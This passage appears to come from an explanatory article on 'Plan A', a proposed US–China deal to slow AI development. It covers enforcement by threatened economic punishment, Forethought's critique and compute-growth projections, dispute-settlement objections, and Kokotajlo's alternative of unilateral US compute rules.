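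That makes the penalty uneven. The United States could punish Chinese cheating and come out relatively stronger, but punishing American cheating would leave China relatively weaker, and both economies would suffer badly. Forethought objects more broadly that nuclear deterrence works because neither side dares to strike first, whereas Plan A needs a state to strike first, knowing that the other will strike back. A president might decide that a suspected breach did not justify wrecking the economy.

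If nobody carried out the threat, a race would be much faster than it would have been without the deal. Forethought calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes this kind of race about five times faster. At that rate, a year of progress would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

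Kokotajlo agrees that the penalty would be extremely costly, and says it should be, so that nobody uses it in a quarrel about tariffs. If a danger seemed too small to justify it, the countries would have to bargain. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on an online forum, objects that the plan has no procedure for that bargaining. In the plan's own example, a Chinese company works on AI that keeps learning after its release, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents shout and threaten until they agree. The critique doubts that either country would make its economy vulnerable to its rival without knowing how such disputes would be settled. One of the plan's authors replied that handling them case by case would still be better than what happens now. Giving a third party a tie-breaking vote would be hard, since any party that one side trusted would probably worry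 the other.

Forethought would reverse the plan by stopping the growth of compute and letting training methods improve slowly. If that deal collapsed, the countries would still have to build new data centres before they could race at full speed. The deal would also preserve the American advantage in compute, so Washington would probably like it more and Beijing less. Kokotajlo considers it a reasonable alternative, but worries that states can't undo the invention of a method the way they can destroy a data centre.

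The AI Futures Project puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to want it, because a country in the lead tends to think things are going well. He now believes the plan should have started with American regulation and then invited China to join. For example, the United States could require its AI companies to use at least 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving at most 20% for research and training, which now take perhaps half. He guesses this would slow American progress by 25% to 50%, and expects China to slow down too, because its labs copy so much from American ones. If he is wrong about China, the United States could lose most of its lead within a year. But Washington could drop its own rule as soon as it saw that happening, without asking Beijing or destroying anything.
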